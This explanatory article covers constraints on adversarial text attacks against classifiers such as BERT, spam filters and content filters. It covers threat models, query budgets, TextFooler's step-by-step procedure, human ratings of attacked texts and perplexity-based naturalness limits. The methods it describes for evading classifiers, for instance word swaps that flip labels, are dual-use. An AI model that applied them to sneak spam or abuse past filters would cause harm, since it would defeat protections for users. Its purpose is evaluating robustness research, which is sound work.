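# Constraints on adversarial text changes against text classifiers

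## Text classifiers, adversarial changes and the limits placed on them

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and systems that flag abusive comments or sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. An adversarial text change is a rewording that makes a classifier choose the wrong category while the text still serves its purpose for a human reader. Researchers study these changes to learn how reliable a classifier is when someone is trying to evade it. Almost any classifier fails if the attacker may write anything, so the informative results concern changes within limits, and much of what a study finds depends on the limits it sets.

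Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give a harmless example in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. After training on reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, BERT, a language-processing network that Google released in 2018, correctly labels the film review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." as negative. Changing "film" to "films" makes the label positive, although no reader would take the new sentence for a recommendation of the film.

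The classifier's input is a string of characters. Software first cuts the string into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then computes one score per category, usually scaled so that the scores add up to 1. The simplest way to choose a label is to take the category with the highest score. Spam filters often use a threshold instead and send a message to the junk folder only if its spam score exceeds, say, 0.9, because losing a genuine email usually does more harm than letting an advertisement through. To pass such a filter, an attacker only needs to push the score below the threshold.

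### The formal problem

Morris and colleagues write the classifier as a function F, which takes a text x and returns a label. The attack starts from an x that F labels correctly and proposes a changed text, x_adv. A goal function G(F, x_adv) is true if the attacker got the desired error. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label; with only two categories these come to the same thing. Then there are the constraints C1 to Cn, tests that each return true or false for the pair (x, x_adv). The attack succeeds only if

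G(F, x_adv) and C1(x, x_adv) and … and Cn(x, x_adv)

are all true. One failed constraint disqualifies the text, however badly it fools the classifier.

The changed versions of x that pass every constraint form its allowed set, and an attack searches that set for a text that F misclassifies. Even a twenty-word review with ten permitted substitutes for each word has 11^20 versions, or about 7 × 10^20. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that therefore separates four parts of an attack: the goal function, the constraints, the transformation that proposes changes, and the search method that chooses among them.

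An adversarial example is a changed input that the classifier gets wrong although its correct label has not changed. Nobody has labelled the changed input, because it did not exist before the attack, so constraints have to substitute for that judgement. Researchers have never agreed on which constraints to use. For example, in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a paraphrasing model to attack a sentiment classifier. They rejected any paraphrase that, according to a second model, contradicted the original with a probability of 0.2 or more. They also required a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.8 (the cosine between the vectors that an encoder gives to the two texts) and a probability of at least 0.5 that the result was acceptable English. After trial and error, they added two more rules. Paraphrases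 had to stay within 30 characters of the original's length, and they could not begin or end with a linking phrase such as "however" unless the original did, because the model could use such phrases to soften a sentence whatever its true class.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes similarity and fluency the objective that the attack maximises, rather than pass-or-fail tests. The only hard conditions are that the label changes and that the number of queries to the classifier stays within a cap. A clumsy rewrite that meets both conditions therefore counts as a success, but with a low score on the objective.

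### Why text has no invisible change

Research on adversarial examples in neural networks first became popular with images, where a limit on the change is easy to state. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda so that the classifier's answer changed to "gibbon". No pixel value moved by more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), the alteration is too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store.

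Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model has n inputs and its weights have average size m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by εmn. Each input still changes by only ε, but the effect grows with n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output.

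A reader who compares two versions of a text can almost always see the difference, even if only one character has been replaced, added or removed. The exceptions are some characters from different alphabets that look the same on a screen but are stored as different codes. Because of them, the claim by Morris and colleagues in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable is very slightly too strong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) divides attacks into two classes. Swaps between lookalike characters belong to the class that aims at visual imperceptibility, where the changed text should look the same as the original. The other class aims at semantic imperceptibility, where the changed text should mean the same.

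Researchers can limit changes to an image to those the eye can't detect, but for text they have to choose a substitute for invisibility and define a test for it. That constraint is part of the definition of the attack, so two researchers who run the same search with different constraints are measuring different things.

### Four families of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints in use into four families. They illustrate each with a violation, made by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

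| Family | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The new text means what the original meant | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Few characters or words differ from the original | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Not arousing suspicion | The text looks as if nobody had altered it | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

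A text can satisfy one family of constraints and violate another. "Winter's day" changes the meaning, but it is grammatical and differs from the original by a single word, so a limit on edits would allow it. "Compares" is ungrammatical but keeps the meaning. "Gonna" keeps the meaning and is grammatical in informal English, but its first recorded use dates from 1806, so a reader who expects Shakespeare is likely to suspect that someone has altered the text.

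Attacks differ in which families of constraints they try to satisfy. Synonym replacement tries to satisfy all four. Deliberate misspelling drops the grammar constraint and relies on the reader to correct the word without effort, while free paraphrase drops the overlap constraint. Nearly every attack includes some test of meaning because preserving the meaning usually preserves the correct label. An exception is the task of telling modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

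Suspicion is the hardest family to define because it depends on the setting. A sentence that seems normal in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. Suspicion also differs from invisibility, because the recipient of a message normally has no original to compare it with and judges only what arrived. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, add that suspicion comes in degrees. In one of their examples, an attack changes the first word of a film review from "graced" to "gaced", which a reader may take for a typo. Another attack on the same review produces "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which few people would take for a typo.

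A search may try hundreds of candidates, too many for a person to judge each one, so researchers leave part of the judgement to a language model, a network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token. Given "Shall I compare thee to a summer's", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, high for "day" and very low for "motorbike". The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Because this product soon becomes tiny, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, and the sum is the text's log-likelihood. Perplexity averages over the tokens, so that texts of different lengths can be compared. Guo and colleagues compute it with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A model used this way is called a reference language model, and it need not be the classifier under attack. Its probabilities reflect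 what was common in its training text, so a rare but genuine sentence can score badly.

### Limits that attackers face and limits that evaluators impose

A spammer's message has to sell something, or there is no point in sending it. No such necessity makes the spammer keep within three edits of some earlier message. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pressed this difference on a field that had, in their view, stopped asking what real attackers can do. They sorted attacks by what the attacker may submit:

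- a given input with a change that no human can detect;
- a given input with any change that preserves its content, as when somebody streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and the viewers put up with odd cropping;
- any input that looks genuine to a human, such as a disguise that must get past both a face-recognition camera and the guards;
- any input that carries a required payload, which covers spam with its advertisement and malware that still has to run;
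- anything at all, the position of a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker needed the change to be undetectable, and found none. A less noticeable change often helps the attacker, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different input.

The realistic limits on adversarial text changes depend on the reader's role in the attack. Tonni and colleagues point out that a fake review or phishing email has to look plausible to the person reading it, but an insult meant to get past a content filter only has to remain insulting. Morris and colleagues note that readers of an illegally shared PDF may know that somebody has altered the document and not care. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares published attacks with practice,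 and the real-world evidence, as Apruzzese and colleagues summarise it, suggests that actual attackers use simple tactics.

Evaluators insist on small changes so that the original labels still apply. Gilmer and colleagues describe the limit on pixel changes as a way to carry labels over, since an image very close to a labelled panda is still a panda and nobody needs to look at it. A cap on synonym swaps serves the same purpose for reviews. Without such a cap, a search could "fool" a sentiment classifier by turning a bad review into a good one, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. The limit keeps the test meaningful even where it doesn't match the constraints on any real attacker.

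A classifier that withstands changes within a limit may still fail against changes beyond it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for a standard set of handwritten digits, which was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in any pixel. They altered only the background, but by any amount. The digits stayed legible and the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also defeated it, after a median of six queries. They also describe a simpler method, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Several published defences had raised the error rate on ordinary inputs, which made them easier to beat this way than no defence at all.

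Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the amount of error matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find errors, repeat them and transfer them to other models. Research on small changes may also reveal something basic about neural networks that later proves useful for security. Neither point shows that a limit to small changes describes real spammers, so a study that uses such a limit to support a claim about spam still needs to justify the connection.

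### What the attacker can see, and how often

Attacks also differ in what the attacker is assumed to know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute gradients, which show how fast each score would change if the numbers representing a token moved slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the response. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this capability query access and notes that the response may be a label or the model's confidences. Attackers can learn much more from confidences than from labels. When "Perfect performance by the actor" becomes "Spotless performance by the actor", an example from *TextAttack*, the classifier goes from 99% positive to 100% negative, and the label alone is enough to show that the edit worked. Most edits fail, however, and a drop from 99% to 70% positive would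 show an attacker with access to scores that the edit was promising, while an attacker who gets only labels would learn nothing because the label would still be positive.

In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call the labels-only setting the most restrictive and the most realistic, and Guo and colleagues agree that most commercial interfaces withhold scores. Roth and colleagues defend using scores because most pretrained models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, report them. Both claims can be true because anyone can download and study a public model, while someone probing a working email filter may have to infer even the label from whether a test message arrives.

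The query budget is the number of texts the attacker may submit. Queries cost money, and a stream of near-identical messages can attract attention. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a social media site might ban an account after its first prohibited upload.

The usual summary measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a valid adversarial example. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 texts right and the attack succeeds on 450 of those 900, the success rate is 50% and the accuracy under attack is 45%.

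The query budget alone can greatly change an attack's success rate. Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler, a synonym-replacement attack that uses the classifier's scores, against BERT on short film reviews. It succeeded on 13.69% of them with 50 queries, 51.87% with 100 and 73.24% with 150. The number of tries per text matters in the same way. Roth and colleagues' attack generates 48 paraphrases and counts as successful if any one of them passes. The classifier's training also matters. Liang and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from 2024, with 100 queries and access only to its labels. They succeeded on 93.5% of question-and-answer texts from Yahoo when the model had not been trained for the task, and on 46.2% after it had.

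The constraints matter at least as much. Both 2026 papers test LeapAttack, an older attack that uses only the classifier's output labels, against BERT on the same collection of film reviews with 100 queries. Liang and colleagues report a success rate of 37.6%, and Guo and colleagues report 93.57%. The most likely explanation is that Guo's group accepted more rewriting. Successful texts had 16.96% of their words changed in its test and 5.0% in Liang's, though the groups also drew different samples and may have differed in other details. In 2020, Morris and colleagues also found that stricter tests of meaning and grammar cut TextFooler's success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

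## Limits on how much is edited and how far the meaning moves

The automatic tests that limit edits and changes of meaning sometimes accept a text whose correct label has changed, which inflates the attack success rate. They also reject some good paraphrases, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

### Counting edits

The simplest limit is on edit distance, usually the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. A program can compute it exactly without a dictionary or a language model, but it has little to do with meaning. Changing "The film is good" to "The film is not good" takes four edits, including the space. Changing "good" to "bad" takes three, and changing "film" to "movie" takes five. A limit of four edits would therefore allow both changes that reverse the meaning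 but rule out the synonym.

Counting words instead of characters removes the penalty on "movie" but still lets "bad" through. Word-swapping attacks usually cap the share of word positions where the two texts differ. At a cap of 10%, an attacker can't change any words in a nine-word sentence, but can change two in a twenty-word review and 21 in a 215-word review, the average length in IMDB, a standard collection of long film reviews. Because such a cap can rule out any change to a short sentence, Liang and colleagues had to restrict one of their test collections to sentences of more than ten tokens.

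A cap on the number of changed words does not by itself preserve meaning, as a recent attack shows. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) caps changes at 15% of words. Its search may change up to 20%, then restores original words, starting where the replacements help the attack least, until the text is back under the cap. With ten queries per review, the attack succeeded against BERT on 99.1% of IMDB reviews. In one sample text, an "engaging" story becomes an "implicate" story and somebody's personal "circumstances" become personal "screenplays". Liu and colleagues report no measure of similarity, grammar or human judgement alongside the success rate, so the 99.1% includes an unknown number of reviews that no longer make sense.

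### Synonym sets and parts of speech

Synonym sets restrict which words may replace which. One source is WordNet, a hand-made database that groups English words by sense. Most words have several senses, so a listed synonym may not fit the sentence. In "I highly recommend it", the word "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and "commend" would be a fair substitute. WordNet also lists a sense meaning to push for something, with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate", but "I highly urge it" would be unnatural in a film review.

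*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 4,140 adversarial examples that the PWWS attack made from news stories by replacing words with WordNet synonyms. Of the 26,600 swaps, about 20% used a synonym in the right sense, 75.4% used one from a different sense, and most of the rest only changed the form of the word. The software that assigned the senses makes mistakes, and WordNet draws very fine distinctions between senses, so some of the 75.4% may be acceptable substitutes. But the error rate would have to be very high for PWWS to be a reliable way of preserving meaning.

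The other common source of candidate replacements is word vectors, lists of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which each word appears. Words with similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions, so "good" and "bad" can have similar vectors despite being antonyms. Counter-fitting, a method from 2016, adjusts the vectors to move known synonyms closer together and known antonyms farther apart. The attack then uses the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the original word's vector as candidates.

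Counter-fitting keeps antonyms out of a word's nearest neighbours, but few of those neighbours are synonyms. Chiang and Lee examined the 30 nearest neighbours of words that an attack had replaced. On average, each set of 30 contained no antonyms, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 synonyms in a wrong sense and 1.55 forms of the original word. The other 27.22 had none of these relations to it in WordNet. Candidates that BERT proposed for a blanked-out word were worse, with 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and an occasional antonym. WordNet leaves out many acceptable substitutes, so some of the 27 are acceptable, but the examples that Chiang and Lee inspected were mostly unrelated words. Most words don't have 30 synonyms, so their 30 nearest neighbours have to include other words.

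Attacks therefore add a part-of-speech check. A tagging program labels the original word and its replacement as noun, verb, adjective and so on, and the attack discards replacements with a different label. The check doesn't compare meanings, so it allows "good" to be replaced with "bad", since both are adjectives. If the set of labels is coarse, it also allows "compare" to be replaced with "compares". It can also fail when a word can be more than one part of speech. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, found that their attack had turned "A man with headphones is biking" into "A man with headphones is motorcycle", because "biking" can be a noun.

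### Checks on the whole sentence

A sentence encoder is meant to catch changes in meaning that a word-by-word check misses. The usual choice is Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (2018), with a minimum set for the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and edited texts. This check may miss an inserted "not", which can reverse the meaning but hardly change the vector because every other word stays in place.

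On long texts, attacks barely lower the similarity score. Liang and colleagues measured six attacks on Yelp reviews, which average 133 words. The attacks changed between 1% and 3.4% of the words, and all scored between 99.3 and 99.5 out of 100. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which studies attacks against automated peer review, reports a similar result with BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token using BERT's vectors. Word-swapping attacks altered about 7% to 14% of the characters in the sentences they touched and still scored above 0.98.

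Jin and colleagues found the opposite weakness on short texts. When they removed the encoder threshold from their attack, average similarity fell from 0.65 to 0.58 on short film reviews, but only from 0.45 to 0.44 on sentences of about eight words, where they consider the encoder less sensitive to changes in meaning. They also found that the similarity score closely followed the share of words changed, with an r-squared of 0.94 (1 would mean that one fully predicts the other) for classification tasks. They took this as a sign that both measures work, but it can equally mean that the encoder was adding little to a count of the changed words, which is a poor guide to meaning.

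Encoders can also be too strict. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) replaces the cosine with a similarity score from a large language model, partly to allow freer rewriting. In its example of a rewritten spam message, the language model rated the new version as similar, but the Universal Sentence Encoder gave a cosine of only 0.2871. A threshold of 0.8, or even 0.5, would have rejected the rewrite. Requiring a high cosine may therefore exclude the kind of rewriting that a spammer would do.

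The last check concerns grammar. LanguageTool, a free proofreading program, applies thousands of hand-written rules, along with statistics on rare word sequences and a language-model test for words that people often confuse. An attack can reject any candidate in which the program finds more errors than in the original. This check does not test meaning, so "The film is not good" passes. Chiang and Lee report that it also failed to detect most wrong verb forms. The rules were written for ordinary prose and work especially poorly on MR, a collection of short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, because its text is all in lower case with spaces around the punctuation.

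### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues published in 2019, combines most of these limits, and later papers still use it as a standard of comparison. It proceeds as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn, query the classifier and record how far the score of the correct label falls. If the label changes, add the rise in the new label's score. Rank the words by the result, leaving out stop words such as "the" and "when".
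2. For the top-ranked word, fetch up to 50 nearest neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors, subject to a minimum cosine.
3. Discard neighbours with a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining neighbour into the text and discard those for which the encoder similarity is too low.
5. Query the classifier with the texts that are left. If any of them changes the label, stop and return the one most similar to the original. Otherwise keep the swap that lowers the correct label's score the most, and return to step 2 with the next word.

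In one successful attack, TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully" in a review describing characters as estranged from reality. The classifier's answer changed from negative to positive. Against BERT, TextFooler cut accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words and using 166 queries per review. On IMDB, it cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%.

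The limits behind these results were looser than the paper suggests. TextAttack's developers rebuilt TextFooler for their library of attacks and described what they found in notes in the source code. The paper gives 0.7 as the minimum cosine between a word and its replacement, but the released program used 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees instead of about 46. For the encoder, the original program mistakenly did not divide the angle between two vectors by π, so its threshold of "0.5" allowed angles up to 0.5 radians, or a minimum cosine of about 0.88.

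TextAttack's version also reproduces three features that weaken the checks. Its part-of-speech test lets nouns and verbs replace each other. The encoder check covers only a 15-word window and skips shorter texts, including the shortest film reviews. It also compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so a text can drift far from the original through small changes that each pass.

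TextFooler partly protects negation. It never inserts words, and it can't remove "not", "no" or "never" because they are on its list of stop words. But the list omits "hardly". In one example, a film that was "always watchable yet hardly memorable" became "always watchable yet just memorable". BERT's classification changed from negative to positive, and a reader's judgment might well change too.

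### Human ratings and tighter limits

Jin and colleagues checked their examples with human judges. On 100 texts from MR, the judges gave the changed version the same label as the original 92% of the time. They also rated each pair of versions as similar (1 point), ambiguous (half a point) or dissimilar (0), and the average score was 0.91.

Morris and colleagues asked a different question in 2020, and the attacks did much worse. They showed paid raters the original and changed texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, for 100 successful examples from each combination of attack and dataset. Ten raters per example scored how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". Those of GeneticAttack, a 2018 attack that repeatedly alters and recombines a population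 of candidate texts, averaged 2.70. Both averages were below 4 ("agree"), the minimum that Morris and colleagues had proposed for a valid example.

The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. People tend to call two sentences similar if the sentences share most of their words, even when their meanings differ. The ratings are also noisy, with only about five of the ten raters, on average, choosing the most common answer.

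LanguageTool found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, cases of "a" or "an" before a plural noun rose from 20 to 294. Raters shown a shuffled mix of original and altered MR reviews correctly judged 69.2% of them as real or computer-altered, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly suspected 19% of the originals.

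Morris and colleagues then used human judgements to set the limits. They asked raters whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, compared the answers with the cosine between the word vectors, and chose a minimum of 0.9. With this minimum, they generated examples at five sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, raters on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. This threshold applies to scores from a version of BERT trained to judge sentence similarity, so it doesn't carry over to the Universal Sentence Encoder. Morris and colleagues also added the grammar checker LanguageTool and called the resulting attack TFAdjusted.

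The tighter attack produced better examples. Average ratings for preserving meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR. Raters' accuracy at telling real from altered reviews fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. The number of new grammatical errors fell to zero, but only because the attack had to pass a check by the same program that later counted them. In one review, TextFooler had changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while the tighter attack changed them to "clever traits".

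Usually, though, the tighter attack found nothing. Its success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR. To see which limit was responsible, Morris and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Limits in force | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| All the tighter limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Tighter limits without the word-vector limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
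| Tighter limits without the sentence-encoder limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Tighter limits without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The word-vector limit accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success. Without it, success on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%, and on IMDB the attack did slightly better than the original TextFooler, even with the sentence threshold at 0.98. This fits the evidence that an encoder's output changes little when a few words are changed in a long review. Removing the grammar checker barely changed the success rate, presumably because the 0.9 word-vector limit had already excluded most of the words that cause grammatical errors.

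Morris and colleagues concluded that BERT was fairly robust to the synonym attacks of the time, provided that the changes preserved meaning and grammar. That is a reasonable reading, but 10.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often a valid adversarial example exists. The tighter limits must have removed some good examples along with the bad ones, since a threshold that suits the average pair of words will reject many true synonyms. The study shows that most of TextFooler's success depended on swaps that people would not accept as synonyms, but it did not count how many acceptable swaps the new limits blocked.

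### Better search or looser limits

Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler and reported that it succeeded more often than GeneticAttack, at 99.7% against 97.0% on IMDB and 95.8% against 70.0% on SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The two attacks differed in their limits as well as their search methods. GeneticAttack required a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between a word and its replacement, while TextFooler required at least 0.5. GeneticAttack also filtered candidates with a language model, whereas TextFooler used a sentence encoder.

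Morris and colleagues separated the effects of search method and limits by running both searches under the same limits on 1,000 MR reviews. TextFooler's search succeeded on 10.6% of reviews under tight limits and 91.1% under TextFooler's own limits, while GeneticAttack's succeeded on 12.0% and 95.0%. The older search, GeneticAttack's, was therefore slightly better both times, and TextFooler's reported advance came from its looser limits. TextFooler's advantage was that it needed far fewer queries, 27 per review under the tight limits compared with more than 4,400 for GeneticAttack.

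Changing the search moved the success rate by one to four percentage points, and changing the limits moved it by about 80. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) extended that test to ten search variants and three sets of limits, again with BERT and MR. With counter-fitted vectors and strict similarity checks, the ten variants succeeded on 17.0% to 21.8% of the reviews. TextFooler's ranking by deletion scored 17.0%, and taking the words in random order scored 17.6%. The same ranking by deletion reached 54.0% when the candidates came from WordNet with a different similarity check, and 53.6% when they came from HowNet, another hand-made dictionary of word meanings.

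Search matters more when the allowed set is large. With HowNet's candidates, the variants ranged from 48.8% to 82.4%. But when a comparison changes both the search and the limits, readers cannot tell which produced the gain. Yoo and colleagues name several earlier papers that made such comparisons, including one that claimed to beat GeneticAttack without placing any limit on meaning.

### Thresholds in 2025 and 2026

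In *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Constraints*, TextAttack's developers, who include members of the same group, advise users to derive thresholds from human evaluation. Recent attacks mostly don't follow this advice. Those published in 2026 by Liang's, Guo's and Liu's groups set no minimum encoder similarity. They cap the share of words changed, or build similarity into the search as a preference.

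Liang and colleagues draw 50 candidates per word from the counter-fitted vectors and choose the one that keeps the sentence vector closest to the original. Their cap on the share of words changed starts at 10% and rises with the number of unused queries, following h = min(h_max, h_base + B/L), where B is the number of queries left and L is the length of the text. For a 20-word review with 20 queries left, B/L is 1, so the limit is h_max, but their list of settings gives no value for it. Fixing the cap at 10% lowered the attack's success rate on MR from 50.6% to 47.2% against an older type of network, so the flexible cap accounts for a small part of the attack's success.

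Guo and colleagues maximise an objective that gives a weight of 0.50 to changing few words, 0.25 to encoder similarity, 0.15 to grammar and 0.10 to perplexity. Volunteers who labelled 50 of the attack's examples from MR chose the original label only 70.4% of the time. The attack had a 93.57% success rate on that dataset, but a good part of those successes were probably reviews whose meaning had become unclear or had changed.

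Two papers from 2025 use similarity thresholds. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* uses one to decide when to stop, because without it the attack may rewrite texts too heavily. *From Insight to Exploit* tests minimum scores of 5 and 7 from its language-model judge. On text-message spam and hate speech, attacks using GPT-4o succeeded slightly more often at 7 than at 5. A stricter threshold allows no additional texts, so the difference must come from chance or from how the threshold affects the rewriting.

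Researchers now routinely give competing attacks the same number of queries, but seldom say whether they also set the same limits. Liang's group gives every attack 100 queries. No attack in its tables changes more than 9% of words on average, which suggests a common cap, though the paper doesn't state one for the rival attacks. A common cap would also help to explain why LeapAttack did so much worse in this test than in Guo's. Liu's group allows rival attacks that query the classifier ten times as many queries as its own attack, but doesn't say whether they had to respect the 15% cap. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) screened more than a dozen of TextAttack's ready-made attacks and kept the two that seemed most promising for their purpose. Each attack came with its own default limits, so the screening was partly a comparison of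 those limits.

Some studies use better designs. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) compares ways of choosing which word to attack, using replacements from WordNet, and reports similarity and the amount of text changed alongside the success rate. Guo's group compares attacks that use only the classifier's labels, and gives each one the same kind of random rewrite to start from and the same number of queries. The attacks therefore have the same success rate, and the group compares the quality of their texts. With 100 queries per review on MR, Guo's attack changed 12.41% of the words, while the other four changed between 16.23% and 27.17%.

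## Measuring naturalness with a reference language model

The phrase "clever smithereens", in a description of a film, passed TextFooler's checks on synonyms, parts of speech and sentence similarity. The phrase is grammatical, but people hardly ever write it. A reference language model can catch such phrases because it gives low probabilities to words that seldom appeared in similar contexts in its training text.

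### From token probabilities to perplexity

A model such as GPT-2 works from left to right, so the probability of a text with N tokens, t1 to tN, follows from the chain rule:

P(t1, …, tN) = p(t1) × p(t2 | t1) × … × p(tN | t1, …, tN−1)

Perplexity divides the log-likelihood, log P, by the number of tokens, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(−log P / N)

Suppose a reference model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.25. Their product is 0.00025, and its natural logarithm is −8.29. The average negative log-probability is therefore 2.07 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), and the perplexity is 7.95. A model that assigned equal probability to eight tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 8.

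Replacing a word changes the probability of that word and of every token after it, since the model conditions on everything so far. If the log-likelihood falls by Δ in total and the number of tokens stays the same, then

new perplexity = old perplexity × exp(Δ / N)

Most of the differences between naturalness limits follow from the N in this formula.

### Ceilings, drops and dilution

In the table, x is the original text and x′ the changed one.

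| Form of limit | Condition for accepting x′ | What one bad word does in a long text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity ceiling | perplexity(x′) ≤ c | Moves the score very little |
| Perplexity ratio | perplexity(x′) / perplexity(x) ≤ r | Moves the score very little |
| Maximum drop | log P(x′) ≥ log P(x) − δ | Counts in full |
| Window score | As above, but only for the words around the change | Counts in full |
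| Pseudo-perplexity | A ceiling or ratio, using a model that sees the words on both sides | Moves the score very little |
| Trained classifier | Probability of "acceptable" or "unaltered" above a threshold | Depends on the classifier's training |

A text with an average negative log-likelihood of 4.0 nats per token has a perplexity of 54.6. A substitution that adds 5 nats to the total raises the perplexity to 70.1 if the text has 20 tokens, but only to 56.0 if it has 200. A perplexity ceiling of 60 would therefore rule out the substitution in the shorter text and allow it in the longer one. A ceiling of 100 would allow two such substitutions in the shorter text and 24 in the longer one.

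Ten of these substitutions in the 200-token text would also bring its perplexity to 70.1. Perplexity thus measures the density of odd words, much as a percentage cap limits the density of edits. Density may be the wrong measure of how suspicious a text looks, because a single phrase like "clever smithereens" can reveal the tampering however much ordinary prose surrounds it.

Even when the changed text is compared with the original, an odd word raises perplexity less in a longer text, because perplexity averages over tokens. If perplexity may rise by at most 10%, the total log-likelihood may fall by 1.9 nats in a 20-token text and by 19 in a 200-token one. Limiting the drop in total log-likelihood avoids this averaging, but it can be too strict for long texts. Ten good synonyms that each lower it by 2 nats would exceed a limit of 5, although none of them looks odd.

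Dilution also works with meaningless text. In an example from *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), adding a long string of nonsense words before a short Chinese message lowered its perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured the effect of length on 2,786 texts from well-regarded Wikipedia articles, using the large version of GPT-2. Most texts under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the values became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. In one example, two sentences about Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately, but 60.6 together. Averaging alone can't bring the combined score below both separate scores, so the second sentence must have become easier to predict once the model had the first as context. Short texts therefore tend to have higher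 perplexity, both because each odd word counts for more in the average and because the model has less context for predicting the other words.

### Jia and colleagues' likelihood rule

A window score avoids dilution by ignoring distant parts of the text. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues devised one in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) while revising GeneticAttack's constraints. GeneticAttack judged each substitution against the already altered text, so each change could affect which others were allowed, and the meaning could drift as in TextAttack's version of TextFooler. Jia and colleagues found that the drift could be large. When they linked each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours, then to its neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

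Their rule always starts from the original text. The candidates for the word x_i are its eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, less any that lie beyond a distance limit. A candidate w is allowed if

log P(x_{i−6}, …, x_{i−1}, w, x_{i+1}, …, x_{i+6}) ≥ log P(x_{i−6}, …, x_{i+6}) − δ, with δ = 5

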